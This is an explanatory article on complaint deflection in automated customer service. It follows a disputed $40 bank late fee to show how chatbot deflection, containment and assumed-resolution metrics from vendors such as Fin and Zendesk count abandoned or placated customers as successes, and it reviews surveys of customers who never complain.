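# Complaint deflection in automated customer service, and what it shows about systems scored on reducing complaints

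## How a complaint travels through an automated service system

Complaint deflection is the practice of directing customers with problems to recorded menus, help pages and software so that fewer of them reach a human employee. Companies began with phone menus, added chatbots to their websites and apps, and now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can view and change a customer's account. They often judge these systems by the deflection rate, the share of support contacts that never reach a human agent. This rate rises both when the system solves a customer's problem and when the customer gives up.

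For example, a woman has a credit card bill due on the 5th of the month and pays it on the 3rd. Her bank doesn't record the payment until the 9th and charges her a $40 late fee, which she wants refunded.

### The first message

A customer opens her bank's app and asks what a $40 fee is for. This is an inquiry, a request for information that alleges no wrong. If she writes that she paid on time and wants the fee removed, she has made a complaint. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates finance in the United Kingdom, defines complaints broadly. The definition in its handbook's glossary covers any expression of dissatisfaction, "whether justified or not", that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience, so a customer can make a complaint without using the word.

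American credit card law is stricter about how a customer complains. Under *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a rule published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, a bank's failure to credit a payment properly counts as a billing error. The customer must report it in writing, and the notice must arrive within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A message in the app counts as written notice if the bank has announced that it accepts electronic notices and the customer uses the channel it names. A request for a copy of a receipt doesn't count as notice if it alleges no error. For errors in electronic transfers, such as debit card payments, a phone call is enough, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication. Whether the same grievance sets a legal deadline for the bank can therefore depend on the type of card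 and the channel the customer uses.

In either case, her message is a complaint signal, meaning any recorded sign of discontent, such as a call, a ticket, a bad rating or a formal complaint. A customer who is annoyed by the fee but pays it without complaining sends no signal, even though the bank also owes her $40.

### Menu, script and agent

Suppose she phones first. A recorded menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response, routes her call based on a key press or a spoken word. It may also read out a balance. It cannot judge whether she owes the fee, and if "fees" is not among the options, she has to guess the nearest one. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) quotes a person who denied owing a debt that a collector was pursuing. The phone prompts kept asking for details of an account the person did not have.

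A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree or matches keywords to preset replies. The words "late fee" might bring up an article about how late fees work. According to the CFPB, such a bot may recognise a dispute only when the customer happens to use the right words, and even then it may only repeat the disputed information. In this case it would tell her that her payment arrived on the 9th, which is the error she is reporting. If she rephrases, gets the same article again and cannot reach a person who can act, she is in what the CFPB calls a "doom loop".

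Even a scripted bot may be able to act on a complaint, though. According to the CFPB, US Bank's rule-based Smart Assistant can transfer money and dispute transactions. A bank could program a rule that refunds any late fee under $50 to a customer who has not had one refunded in the past year. The bot would then return the $40 without understanding what she had written.

Current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to generate text. Engineers connect the model to "tools", software functions it can call. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents in use at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The paper distinguishes workflows, in which the developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses a tool, reads the result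 and chooses again until it finishes, fails or needs more from the customer. Nubank's agent for missing cards has three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a new card.

An agent for the $40 complaint would need similar tools, one to read the payment history and one to write a credit to the account. It could take her message in her own words, find the payment of the 3rd, compare it with the due date, apply the credit and tell her so. Two of Nubank's design rules are important here. An action must be safe to repeat, because a model that gets an unclear result may try again and could otherwise refund her twice. The agent must also wait until the system reports success before confirming an outcome, or it can announce a refund that never happened.

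A system can be called an "agent" without being able to do any of this. The first version that Gupta and colleagues tested could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a human. It spoke fluently, but it could have done less for our customer than a crude script with a refund rule. Later versions gained step-by-step routines, access to delivery and customer data, and the power to reissue a card without human help. The share of customers who settled the matter without a human rose by 29 percentage points, and a satisfaction score rose by 37. The team also made many other changes, so these figures do not measure the effect of the added powers alone.

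### Who can pay the $40

The bank's own policy sets who may issue refunds and up to what amount, and software permissions enforce it. Nubank's agents make no unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits, and customers can contest the outcome.

If an automated system or junior agent lacks the authority to resolve a complaint, the complaint needs escalation, which means passing the customer to someone with more authority. Nubank's agent escalates when a case falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data, or when its confidence in an answer is low. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that 87% thought companies using generative AI for service must offer access to a human.

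How well a handover from AI to a human goes depends on what triggered it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines an August 2024 field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. An AI agent under human supervision took on 11,069 chats about standard problems, and 35% of them ended without a human stepping in. In 44%, monitoring software passed the chat to a person because the request was beyond the agent. Those customers came back about the same problem no more often than similar customers served only by humans, and they gave similar ratings, though their chats took 19% longer. In another 9%, the software passed the chat on because it detected frustration. The rate of repeat contact for these chats was 6 percentage points higher than for comparable human-only chats, and ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. These comparisons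 rely on matching similar chats, so some of the gap may come from customers who were harder to satisfy from the start. But workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions when they took over chats with frustrated customers.

A caller who reaches a human may still not have reached someone who can pay. Taobao's service workers also follow decision trees, which prescribe their replies and actions. If the employee who answers our customer can credit at most $25, the customer has to wait for a supervisor to approve the $40.

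If she has given valid written notice, the law requires the bank to acknowledge it within 30 days unless it has already settled the matter. Within two complete billing cycles, and 90 days at most, the bank must either correct the error and credit her account or investigate and explain in writing why it will not. In the meantime, she may withhold the disputed amount. The bank may also credit the $40 without investigating, which is probably cheaper.

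### Four endings and one record

Her complaint can end in redress, which means fixing the problem she complained about, for example with a refund, a repair or a corrected record. Here the bank returns the $40, along with any interest that resulted from its mistake.

The complaint can end in a reasoned refusal, where the bank investigates, decides that it owes nothing and gives reasons that the customer can then challenge. In her case that decision would be wrong, but plenty of customers who dispute a late fee did pay late. Under the UK rules in the FCA's *DISP 1 Treating complainants fairly*, a firm may reject a complaint if it gives its reasons and tells the customer that she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles such disputes.

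Abandonment means giving up on a complaint while the problem remains. For example, a customer might give up on disputing a $40 fee after forty minutes because the bot has sent her the same article for the third time and she has to collect her children.

The last ending is pacification, which reduces a complainant's anger or wish to complain without giving redress. The system apologises, thanks her for her loyalty and assures her that the fee is under review, but doesn't refund it. One complaint in the CFPB report comes close to this. A bank's chat service promised a customer that it would open a dispute and that a conditional credit would follow within 48 hours. Days later no dispute existed, and a second chat agent made the same promise. The complaint doesn't show whether anyone meant to put the customer off or the bank simply made a mistake. The first promise also didn't placate the customer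 for long, since they came back.

Now consider what the bank's contact log holds if each version of the story ends in the chat window.

| Ending | Where the $40 is | Why she closes the chat | Entry in the contact log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress | Back in her account | She has what she asked for | Closed, no transfer, no further message |
| Reasoned refusal | With the bank, which has given reasons | She has an answer | Closed, no transfer, no further message |
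| Abandonment | With the bank | She has run out of time or patience | Closed, no transfer, no further message |
| Pacification | With the bank | She thinks someone is dealing with it | Closed, no transfer, no further message |

The bank has better evidence. Its ledger shows whether it returned the $40, which separates redress from the other outcomes, and an agent built like Nubank's logs every tool call. Someone has to read the conversation to tell a refusal from a brush-off. All of this takes a deliberate effort to join records that different departments keep, and some organisations have trouble with far simpler counts. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026), which oversees the US tax agency, the IRS, audited the agency's chat services and found that its collection arm had expanded them with no performance measures and unreliable data. FedScoop reported from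 the audit that the statistics for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended but only 613,056 chats.

Asking customers for ratings does not reliably show whether their complaints were resolved. Wang and colleagues report that customers on Taobao rated 17% of chats. The platform also counts repeat contacts, and in 43% of chats the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. Repeat contacts are more informative than ratings, but they don't distinguish customers who gave up from those who were paid. UK rules go further by letting a firm treat a complaint as resolved within three business days only if the complainant has indicated acceptance; silence is not enough. This test would catch abandonment but often miss pacification, because a customer who believes her refund is coming may well say yes.

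The blind spot also turns up in theory. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a service in which a chatbot tries every task first and the failures join a queue for a human. For each type of task the queue follows

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + A(t) − D(t),

where Q is the backlog, A is 1 when the chatbot fails on a new task of that type and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 when the human completes one. A task leaves the system when the chatbot succeeds or the human finishes, and the equation has no term for a customer who walks away. The control method learns the chatbot's success rate from observed outcomes. If a firm fed it logs that count silence as success, it would overrate a bot that wears people down.

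### When the count becomes the goal

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less accurate when it is used as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. If a parent pays a child for each book finished, the child will soon choose very thin books. The number of finished books rises, but it is no longer a good measure of how much the child reads.

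Calls about late fees follow a similar pattern. When nobody is rewarded for reducing them, a drop in calls may well mean that the bank has stopped charging fees in error. Once a manager's bonus depends on the drop, the manager can earn it by either repairing the payment software or hiding the phone number, and hiding the number is quicker.

### How much service is automated

No official statistic directly shows how common AI is in customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the US Census Bureau's business survey and found that about 18% of firms used AI. Only about one business in ten responded to the survey. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32% from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the paper's abstract. Among firms using AI, 52% applied it to sales and marketing, the most common function. The published summary gives no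 separate share for customer service. Based on firms' own plans, Bonney and colleagues expected the share using AI to reach about 22% by autumn 2026.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of those using AI called their use extensive. These surveys cover AI, so they provide little information about older phone menus and scripts, which have been common for years. The CFPB found in 2023 that the ten largest US commercial banks all already had chatbots.

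Counts of actual conversations are rarer. On Taobao in August 2024, 5.8% of chats in the experiment were of a kind the AI agent could take, but this figure is more than two years old and comes from one company. Searchlab (2026), a site that collects such statistics, lists higher figures of 30% and 50% but warns that they are service teams' own estimates from a 2025 vendor survey. Customers are also using AI themselves. Gartner (2026) found them about three times more likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem than the company's own chatbot.

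This setting interests people who worry about governments run by metrics, because a state that scored its offices on falling complaints could record the same four outcomes as one entry. With a bank, someone with access to the accounts can at least check whether it refunded the $40.

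## What deflection, containment and resolution rates count

A company that runs a chatbot usually follows its performance through a few percentages. The deflection rate covers every support contact the company receives:

deflection rate = contacts that never reach a human ÷ all contacts

The containment rate leaves out customers who went straight to a person:

containment rate = automated conversations that end inside the system ÷ conversations begun with the system

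Suppose 2,000 customers make contact in a week. Half phone the staff directly and half start with the bot, and 700 of the bot's 1,000 conversations end without a transfer to staff. Deflection is 35% (700 of all 2,000 customers) and containment is 70% (700 of the 1,000 who started with the bot).

A resolution rate adds a condition. The bot must have given an answer, and afterwards the customer must either confirm that it helped or not ask for anything more:

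resolution rate = (confirmed resolutions + assumed resolutions) ÷ conversations the bot took part in

These measures all differ from the true resolution rate, which is the share of contacts in which the bot settles the problem, either by providing redress or by correctly refusing it and giving reasons. The table shows how each measure counts the four ways the complaint about the $40 late fee could end in the chat window.

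| Measure | Redress | Reasoned refusal | Abandonment | Pacification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Containment | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Assumed resolution | Success if she then says nothing | Success if she then says nothing | Success if she had received any answer | Success if she then says nothing |
| Confirmed resolution | Success if she says so | Success if she accepts it in words | Not counted | Success if she says thanks |
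| True resolution | Success | Success if the refusal is correct | Failure | Failure |

Only the last row depends on whether the bank owed her the money and paid it.

### How Fin counts silence

Fin is an AI agent that answers customers by chat, email and phone. Its maker, formerly called Intercom and now also called Fin, publishes detailed counting rules and bills according to them. The business software company Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in September (Salesforce, 2026).

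In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page, Sher explains that a resolution is confirmed when the customer answers with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind, at most once per conversation. Intercom's glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* calls confirmed resolutions "hard" and assumed ones "soft". It defines an autonomous resolution as one in which the agent carries out the required action and confirms the result with the customer, but its resolution rate also includes soft resolutions.

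Fin's pricing page sets the period of silence at 24 hours after the last answer for companies that use Fin inside another vendor's help desk. The page for Intercom's own platform gives no number. An Intercom support engineer also gave 24 hours in a 2025 forum thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, started by a customer called bosbeest.

If our customer asks for her $40 back, gets an article about how late fees work and closes the window, the bank pays $0.99 for an assumed resolution. If Fin's last message was a question, such as which card she means, her silence counts as abandonment and the bank pays nothing. Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a customer who leaves in frustration after an answer. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and escalates, and Sher advises companies to set up rules that make this more likely.

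Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* also defines a deflection rate, which includes everyone in the resolution rate plus customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one. If a bank customer types "No, I paid on time" and gives up, her conversation counts as deflected but not resolved, so the bank can see some of its failures by comparing the two rates.

Intercom's most important correction to the count is to deduct a resolution when the customer returns to the same thread and asks for more help, even in a later billing period. If she phones, emails or starts a new chat instead, the first resolution stands. evidueMaker (2026), a forum user who was considering building a product to audit these counts, asked other customers how often this happens, and nobody who replied had a figure. Fin reports how many customers start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours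 of a resolution, but that figure can't include calls to a phone line that runs on other software, and the billing rules don't provide refunds based on it.

### Disputes over the count

Fin users disagree about how often assumed resolutions are wrong. In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), bosbeest reported that Fin had taken part in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, but 9 of those were not. That leaves 7 resolved tickets out of 40, or 17.5%, although the post gives 12.5%. Wright (2026) made a similar complaint without numbers in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*. A user who replied to evidueMaker had audited a workspace with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of wrong assumed resolutions. This user mostly blamed customers who had ignored Fin's directions or disliked a correct answer. People who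 post on a vendor's forum are not a random sample, so these reports show that the error occurs but not how common it is.

Another dispute is over whether Intercom should charge when an employee takes over from Fin. When bosbeest's team saw Fin give a wrong answer, they stepped in before the customer could ask for a person, and Intercom still charged for a resolution. According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule this way to stop companies from avoiding payment by interrupting Fin after every correct answer. At an event in May 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from a human would cancel the charge. Days later, its staff wrote on the forum that the announcement had been a mistake and that the charge applied unless the customer asked for further help. That rule remains on the current help page.

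Other descriptions of the rules also conflict. According to Stripe's case study *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. The help pages contradict this, and they also contradict each other on what happens when a customer asks for a person, is prompted for more details and then goes silent. According to *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin marks the conversation as resolved and Intercom charges for it, but according to Sher's *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat*, Fin passes it to the human team and Intercom doesn't charge.

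Intercom charges for resolutions by Fin, so it has a direct interest in the count. Fin's *Sunday Edition #12*, a company newsletter, describes how the firm made a higher AI resolution rate its one shared goal. However, a pricing change in March 2026 weakened the incentive to keep people away from staff. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that the company now also charges when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a human. It still charges nothing when a customer simply demands a person.

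The denominator of Fin's resolution rate changed in July 2026. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750, has the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolves 250. The resolution rate is 33% (250 ÷ 750) under the old definition and 50% (250 ÷ 500) under the new one, although Fin has helped no additional customers. The excluded conversations include those in which the customer asked for a person before asking a question, so the customers who most want to avoid the bot no longer lower its score. Fin's automation rate, which divides resolutions by all conversations, stays at 25%.

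This makes Fin's published averages hard to compare over time. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% in March 2026, and Salesforce reported 76% in September. Fin may well have improved, but Salesforce did not state in its announcement which denominator it used.

### A thousand contacts

Suppose 1,000 customers start with a bot. The bot solves the problem for 400 of them, another 300 leave with theirs unsolved, and the other 300 reach a human.

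containment = (400 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 70%

true resolution by the bot = 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%

The gap of 30 percentage points represents the 300 people the bot failed. Suppose that 60 of them reopen the thread, 90 return by another channel and 150 stay silent. A vendor that deducts reopened threads, as Intercom does, gets a score of (700 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or 64%. Tracing and deducting the 90 who returned by another channel would lower the score to 55%. The other 15 points of the gap represent people who never returned, so they can't be found by counting repeat contacts. If every contained customer had received an answer, the company would pay $633.60 for 640 resolutions at $0.99 each, including $237.60 for 240 people the bot had not helped.

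Returning customers can even raise the score. If the 90 customers open new chats, get the same useless answer and give up, the log holds 1,090 conversations, of which 730 (67%) count as successes after the correction for reopened threads. That score is 3 points higher than if the 90 had phoned, although the bot has failed them twice.

Now the company hides the option to reach a human, and 100 of the 300 people who would have used it give up.

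| | Human option visible | Human option hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the bot | 400 | 400 |
| Left the bot with the problem unsolved | 300 | 400 |
| Reached a human | 300 | 200 |
| Containment before corrections | 70% | 80% |
| True resolution by the bot | 40% | 40% |

Containment rises by 10 points, but the bot helps no more customers than before. If the human staff can solve every case that reaches them, the number of customers helped by either the bot or the staff falls from 700 to 600.

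### Zendesk, Salesforce and Microsoft

Zendesk, another vendor of customer-service software, waits until a customer has gone 72 hours without following up, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the bot satisfied the request. If the model judges that it did, Zendesk calls the conversation a "verified resolution". Otherwise, it calls the conversation a "contained resolution". Zendesk reports both but charges only for verified resolutions. It doesn't charge for an "assisted escalation", in which a human finishes the job, even if the bot collected information first. *A practical guide to Zendesk automated resolutions in 2026*, a blog post by the competitor eesel AI, lists a price of $1.50 per charged resolution for companies that commit in advance and $2.00 for resolutions beyond their allowance.

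Until May 18, 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate was the verified share of all conversations. As Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) sets out, the rate now adds the contained ones:

before: verified ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified)

after: (contained + verified) ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified)

A conversation that fails the check therefore now raises the headline rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts with the human option visible, suppose the 60 people who reopen their thread do so within 72 hours and reach a human, and the language model judges every other conversation correctly. Then 400 conversations are verified, 240 are contained and 360 are assisted escalations. The old formula gives the true figure of 40%, while the new one gives 64%. Zendesk told its customers that their rates might rise.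 Its dashboard shows verified and contained conversations separately, so a manager can still recover the 40%, but one who reports only the headline rate will overstate the true figure.

Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, reports abandonment as a separate rate. Salesforce's training page *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores* defines it as the share of sessions that time out (after two hours by default) or end without engagement. The page defines deflection in two ways. The deflection rate covers sessions that ended without escalation, but the outcome chart labels a session "deflected" only if the user chose to end it. In the page's made-up example, a resort's bot has a deflection rate of 38%, an escalation rate of 42% and an abandonment rate of 27%. These add up to 107%, and under the first meaning, a 42% escalation rate would imply a 58% deflection rate. One plan in Salesforce's *Agentforce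 Pricing* costs $2 per conversation, regardless of how the software labels the ending.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building such agents, also counts some sessions as resolved when the customer stops replying. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a session that times out counts as "resolved implied" if an agent built on generative AI has no plan still waiting for the user's input. Sessions that time out after 30 minutes without being classed as resolved or escalated count as abandoned. As with Fin, whether a customer's silence counts as success depends partly on what the software was doing when the customer left.

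### What customers report

Asking customers directly produces much lower figures. Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that they fully resolved only 14% of their service issues through self-service, which includes websites and help pages as well as bots. For issues that customers called "very simple", the figure was 36%. In a 2020 Gartner survey of more than 6,000 customers, the overall figure was 13%.

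The 14% isn't directly comparable with Fin's 76%. It is a share of all service issues, including those of customers who never tried self-service, while Fin's rate covers only conversations in which Fin had a chance to answer. In the survey, 73% of customers had tried self-service at some point, and dividing 14 by 73 suggests a success rate of about 19% among them. The survey also predates most of the AI agents that can change an account, so it is weak evidence of how well a good one performs in late 2026. Still, its figure is based on customers' own judgment of whether the problem was over, rather than an inference from their silence.

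Resolution rates also vary widely by type of problem. BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot* reproduces a Gartner survey of 497 customers from the winter of 2022–23. Among customers who used a chatbot, 58% resolved a return or cancellation, but only 17% resolved a billing dispute, such as our late fee. A company's average could therefore rise simply because it received more returns and fewer disputes.

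### Satisfaction surveys

The usual satisfaction score, or CSAT, is the share of positive ratings among the chats that customers rated. It leaves out unrated chats, which made up 83% of chats on Taobao.

The company also decides which customers to survey. According to Sher's guide to setting up Fin, the company can send the survey after a customer replies positively, after a customer stops replying after an answer, or both. If it turns on only the first option, it asks for ratings only from people who have just said they were happy. Neither option is designed to reach customers who leave before Fin answers.

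Even if the company asks everyone for a rating, the score can be distorted if satisfied and dissatisfied customers respond at different rates. Suppose that in the example, 30% of the 400 customers whose problems the bot solved give a rating, all positive, and 5% of the 300 it failed give one, all negative. That makes 120 good ratings and 15 bad ones, a score of 89%, although the bot solved 57% of the conversations it contained. Angry customers may instead be more likely to respond, which would make the score too low, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

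Ratings also don't measure whether customers got the redress they were owed. A customer may give the bot one star after it correctly refuses a request, or five stars after it placates them without fixing the problem.

### Grading by AI

A language model can grade every conversation, including those of customers who never fill in surveys. This improves on counting a customer's silence as a resolution. If a customer asks for a refund and gets an article about late fees, a competent grader should detect that the reply did not address her request.

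The results depend on what the company has the model grade. Agentforce's quality scores cover whether a response is relevant to the question and faithful to the company's help articles. Microsoft grades a sample of answers for completeness, relevance and whether the sources support them. An accurate summary of the bank's fee policy could score well on all of these even if the bank keeps the $40. Salesforce has a separate detector that judges whether a session fully resolved the task. Zendesk also tries to judge the outcome, but its model uses the text of the conversation. If the bot writes that it has refunded the fee, the text is the same whether or not the payment went through, so confirming the refund requires checking the payment record.

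AI grading also misses people who left too little text to judge, such as a customer who closed the window after the greeting. A customer who could not find the chat button, or who gave up in a phone menu, leaves no transcript. A vendor that charges for each resolution its own model approves has a financial interest in a lenient grader. Zendesk's customers have some protection, because Zendesk does not charge for conversations that fail the check.

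### When deflection helps the customer

Deflection is not bad in itself. If a customer forgets his password at eleven at night, an automated system can send him a reset link and he can be back in his account within two minutes. A human agent would add a wait and probably send the same link. Gartner (2025) argues that self-service is about giving customers the easiest and most efficient solution as well as cutting costs. It also found that 60% of service agents fail to promote self-service.

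Automated help for routine problems also benefits customers with harder ones. If 400 people reset their own passwords, staff have more time for a customer disputing a fee. A consultant on Intercom's forum had worked with a software company that received many support requests, and he attributed over half of them to user error or unwillingness to read the documentation. He considered deflection more important than resolution there.

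The best argument for counting silence as success is that most people don't reply to say a reset link worked. If the bot in the example solved 400 problems and only 100 of those customers said so, its confirmed resolution rate would be 10%, which is 30 points below the true rate of 40%. Containment overstates the true rate by the same amount. A company that paid only for confirmed resolutions would pay too little for a good bot and might irritate its customers by asking them an extra question.

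If a customer who asked for help with a password doesn't contact the company again, the company can check its login records to see whether they got back in. This check doesn't work for a complaint about a $40 late fee, because the account works normally whether or not the bank has returned the money.

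## Why people who were not helped stop complaining

When a customer stops replying to her bank's chatbot, the contact log doesn't show why. She may be satisfied, or she may have given up with the problem unsolved, decided it was too small to pursue, or taken it somewhere else.

The customer charged the $40 late fee might stop complaining for any of three reasons. She may be satisfied because the bank corrected its records overnight and the credit appeared in her account the next morning. She may find the matter too small to press even a single button for the money. Or she may be willing to press the button but not to spend another forty minutes in the chat. In that case she has abandoned her complaint because of the hassle cost, which is the time, effort and annoyance of pursuing a complaint.

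She might instead write to a regulator, or ask an outside AI tool to draft a formal notice to the bank. Gartner found that customers turn to such tools far more often than to company chatbots, so someone who closes the chat may still be pursuing the $40. She could also move to another bank, but that wouldn't return her money, so a person can leave a company and abandon a complaint at the same time.

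### Deciding whether to try again

A customer who weighs the matter coolly will make another attempt if

chance that it works × sum at stake > hassle cost of the attempt

Suppose a customer thinks another call to her bank has a one in two chance of recovering the $40 it owes her. The call is worth $20 to her, so if she would pay $15 to avoid the hassle, she calls. After the bank's bot has sent her the same article three times, she may think the chance is only one in five. Another attempt is then worth $8, less than the $15 hassle, so she stops, even though the bank still owes her the money. A company can therefore make people give up by lowering their expectations as well as by making them wait.

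People do not always decide so calmly whether to complain. *Consumer Response to Negative Shopping Experiences* (Larson and Batterson, 2024) reviews decades of research on complaints and cites work that treats emotion as more important than calculation. An angry customer may spend three hours disputing a $40 fee out of principle.

### Finding people who left no record

In the earlier example of 1,000 people who start with a bot, 150 leave with their problem unsolved and never return. The company needs sources other than its chat log to learn about them.

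To reach some of the customers who gave up, a company can draw a random sample from everyone who started a chat, including those who left before getting an answer, and survey them two weeks later about whether they got what they were owed. But people who gave up on the chat may also ignore the survey, and the company can't contact someone who never found the chat button. Researchers can reach these people by surveying households and asking about problems whether or not anyone complained.

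A company can also link its chat, call, email and payment records by account number. In the example, this would let it find the 90 customers who came back by another route. The payment records would confirm that the 150 silent customers never got a refund, but they wouldn't show which of them still want one or have gone to a regulator.

A company can measure the effect of access to a human without asking customers why they stopped complaining. It shows a random half of its customers a button for reaching a human, hides it from the rest and counts how many people in each half get their problem solved. In the earlier example, hiding the button cut the number of customers helped from 700 to 600 in every 1,000. Random assignment would let the company measure that effect even if it couldn't identify any of the 100 additional people who weren't helped. It could also measure the effect of waiting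 time by varying it at random.

### Callers who hang up

Phone queues give a better record than chats of when people give up, because the phone system logs the second at which each caller hangs up. But averaging how long those callers waited can mislead a company, because the average leaves out many of the most patient callers, whom an employee answered before they hung up. If an employee picks up after two minutes, the company learns only that the caller was willing to wait at least two minutes, which statisticians call a censored observation.

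The Erlang-A model, a standard tool for deciding how many people should staff a call centre, handles this with a simplifying assumption. It treats a waiting caller as equally likely to hang up in any given minute, however long she has already waited. It follows that

average patience = total minutes all callers spent waiting ÷ number who hung up

share who hang up = average wait ÷ average patience

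Suppose 100 callers wait a total of 200 minutes and 20 of them hang up. Their average wait is 2 minutes and their average patience is 10 minutes (200 ÷ 20). If the bank cuts staff until the average wait is 4 minutes, the model predicts that 40% will hang up. Real callers are less regular than this, and someone who hears that the wait is half an hour may hang up at once.

A caller who hangs up may ring back at a quieter time or find the answer online, so a hang-up doesn't always mean the person gave up on the complaint. To find out, the company has to check whether the same person made contact again and whether the problem was resolved.

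Replacing the queue with a bot also changes what the company counts. The bot answers immediately, so nobody hangs up while waiting and the queue figures improve. If customers who used to give up after ten minutes on hold now give up after ten minutes of reading help articles, the company records them as contained.

### People who never complain

A national study in the 1970s counted customers who had problems but did not complain. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017) describes the study, which the research firm TARP carried out. Virginia Knauer, a White House adviser and head of the US Office of Consumer Affairs, commissioned it in 1974. In 1976 interviewers visited a national probability sample of 2,513 households and asked what problems people had had with products and services and what they had done about them.

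TARP's name is now attached to a much-repeated statistic. According to OCA's *Consumer Relation Facts for Business*, an archived fact sheet that credits TARP, another 26 customers have problems for every complaint that reaches a company's headquarters. This means that 26 out of 27 customers with problems, or 96%, don't complain to headquarters. IntoTheMinds' blog post *Complaint handling in numbers* gives the same percentage as the share of unhappy customers from whom the average business never hears. The blog's figure probably comes from TARP's ratio, but the two claims differ, because a customer who gets her money back at the shop counter has complained to the business without contacting headquarters.

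Best and Andreasen (1977) report on a second survey from the period in *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, based on telephone interviews with 2,419 people in 34 cities in early 1975. Interviewers asked about 34 kinds of purchase, from groceries to legal services. If someone called a purchase satisfactory, the interviewer still asked how it could have been better. The interviews turned up 8,063 problems. Households did nothing about 60.3% of them. For 6.4%, they only changed brand, seller or buying habits, and for 30.7%, they only complained to the seller.

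Many of these problems were small. Prices were rising fast in 1975, and many people said only that groceries should cost less. When Best and Andreasen excluded problems that were purely about price, the share that led to a complaint rose to 42.3%. It was 52.0% among the remaining problems that people rated, without further prompting, as making a purchase unsatisfactory.

The survey also fits the idea that people weigh the stakes and their chances of success before complaining. Best and Andreasen found that people complained about 58.1% of typically expensive problems with expensive purchases, but only 31.7% of inexpensive problems with inexpensive ones. They also complained more about obvious faults, such as a broken product or a billing error, than about matters of judgment, such as poor design (66.1% against 42.2% for the more strongly felt problems). Customers were satisfied with the outcome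 of 61.6% of complaints about obvious faults, compared with 50.0% of complaints about matters of judgment. This is the pattern one would expect if people stayed silent because they thought they would fail, but it does not prove that they did.

*Complaint as a Problem-Solving Mechanism*, a later article, describes this telephone survey as more useful than the other survey but weaker in method. Both surveys are about fifty years old and predate chatbots. Also, a household that never complained has not, strictly speaking, abandoned a complaint. Still, the surveys establish that a company's complaint file can omit a large share of the problems its customers notice.

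More recent figures vary widely depending on the question asked. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting (CCMC), which advises companies on complaints, has repeated parts of the 1976 survey since 2003. In CCMC's *2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), an online survey of 1,026 people, 72% of households with a problem had complained about their most serious one. Qualtrics, which sells customer-feedback software, surveyed more than 20,000 people in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025 (Zdatny, *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*, 2025). After a bad experience, 29% gave feedback directly to the company involved, down 7.5 percentage points since 2021, and 30% told nobody, up 9.2 points.

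| Survey | What people were describing | Share who did not tell the company |
|---|---|---|
| Best and Andreasen, 1975 | Any problem with a purchase | About 67% |
| Best and Andreasen, 1975 | Problems not purely about price | 58% |
| Best and Andreasen, 1975 | The more strongly felt of those problems | 48% |
| CCMC, 2020 | The household's most serious problem of the year | 28% |
| Zdatny, 2025 | A bad experience with a company | 71% |

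The 28% and the 71% don't contradict each other, since a household is more likely to complain about its worst problem of the year than about a rude cashier. But a single figure for silent customers means little without the survey question behind it.

Silence after a bad experience also doesn't show what people did next. Qualtrics' *2026 global consumer experience trends revealed*, a web page promoting the report, claims that the 30% who tell no one "just switch brands silently". The published figures don't support this. About half of bad experiences led customers to spend less, but the report doesn't show whether the silent customers were the ones who cut back.

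### People who complain and get nothing

The Rage Survey comes closer to measuring abandonment because it covers what happened to people after they complained. In 2020, 58% of complainants told CCMC that they had got nothing. Out of every 100 households with a problem, 28 never complained, so about 42 complained and got nothing, and about 30 complained and got something.

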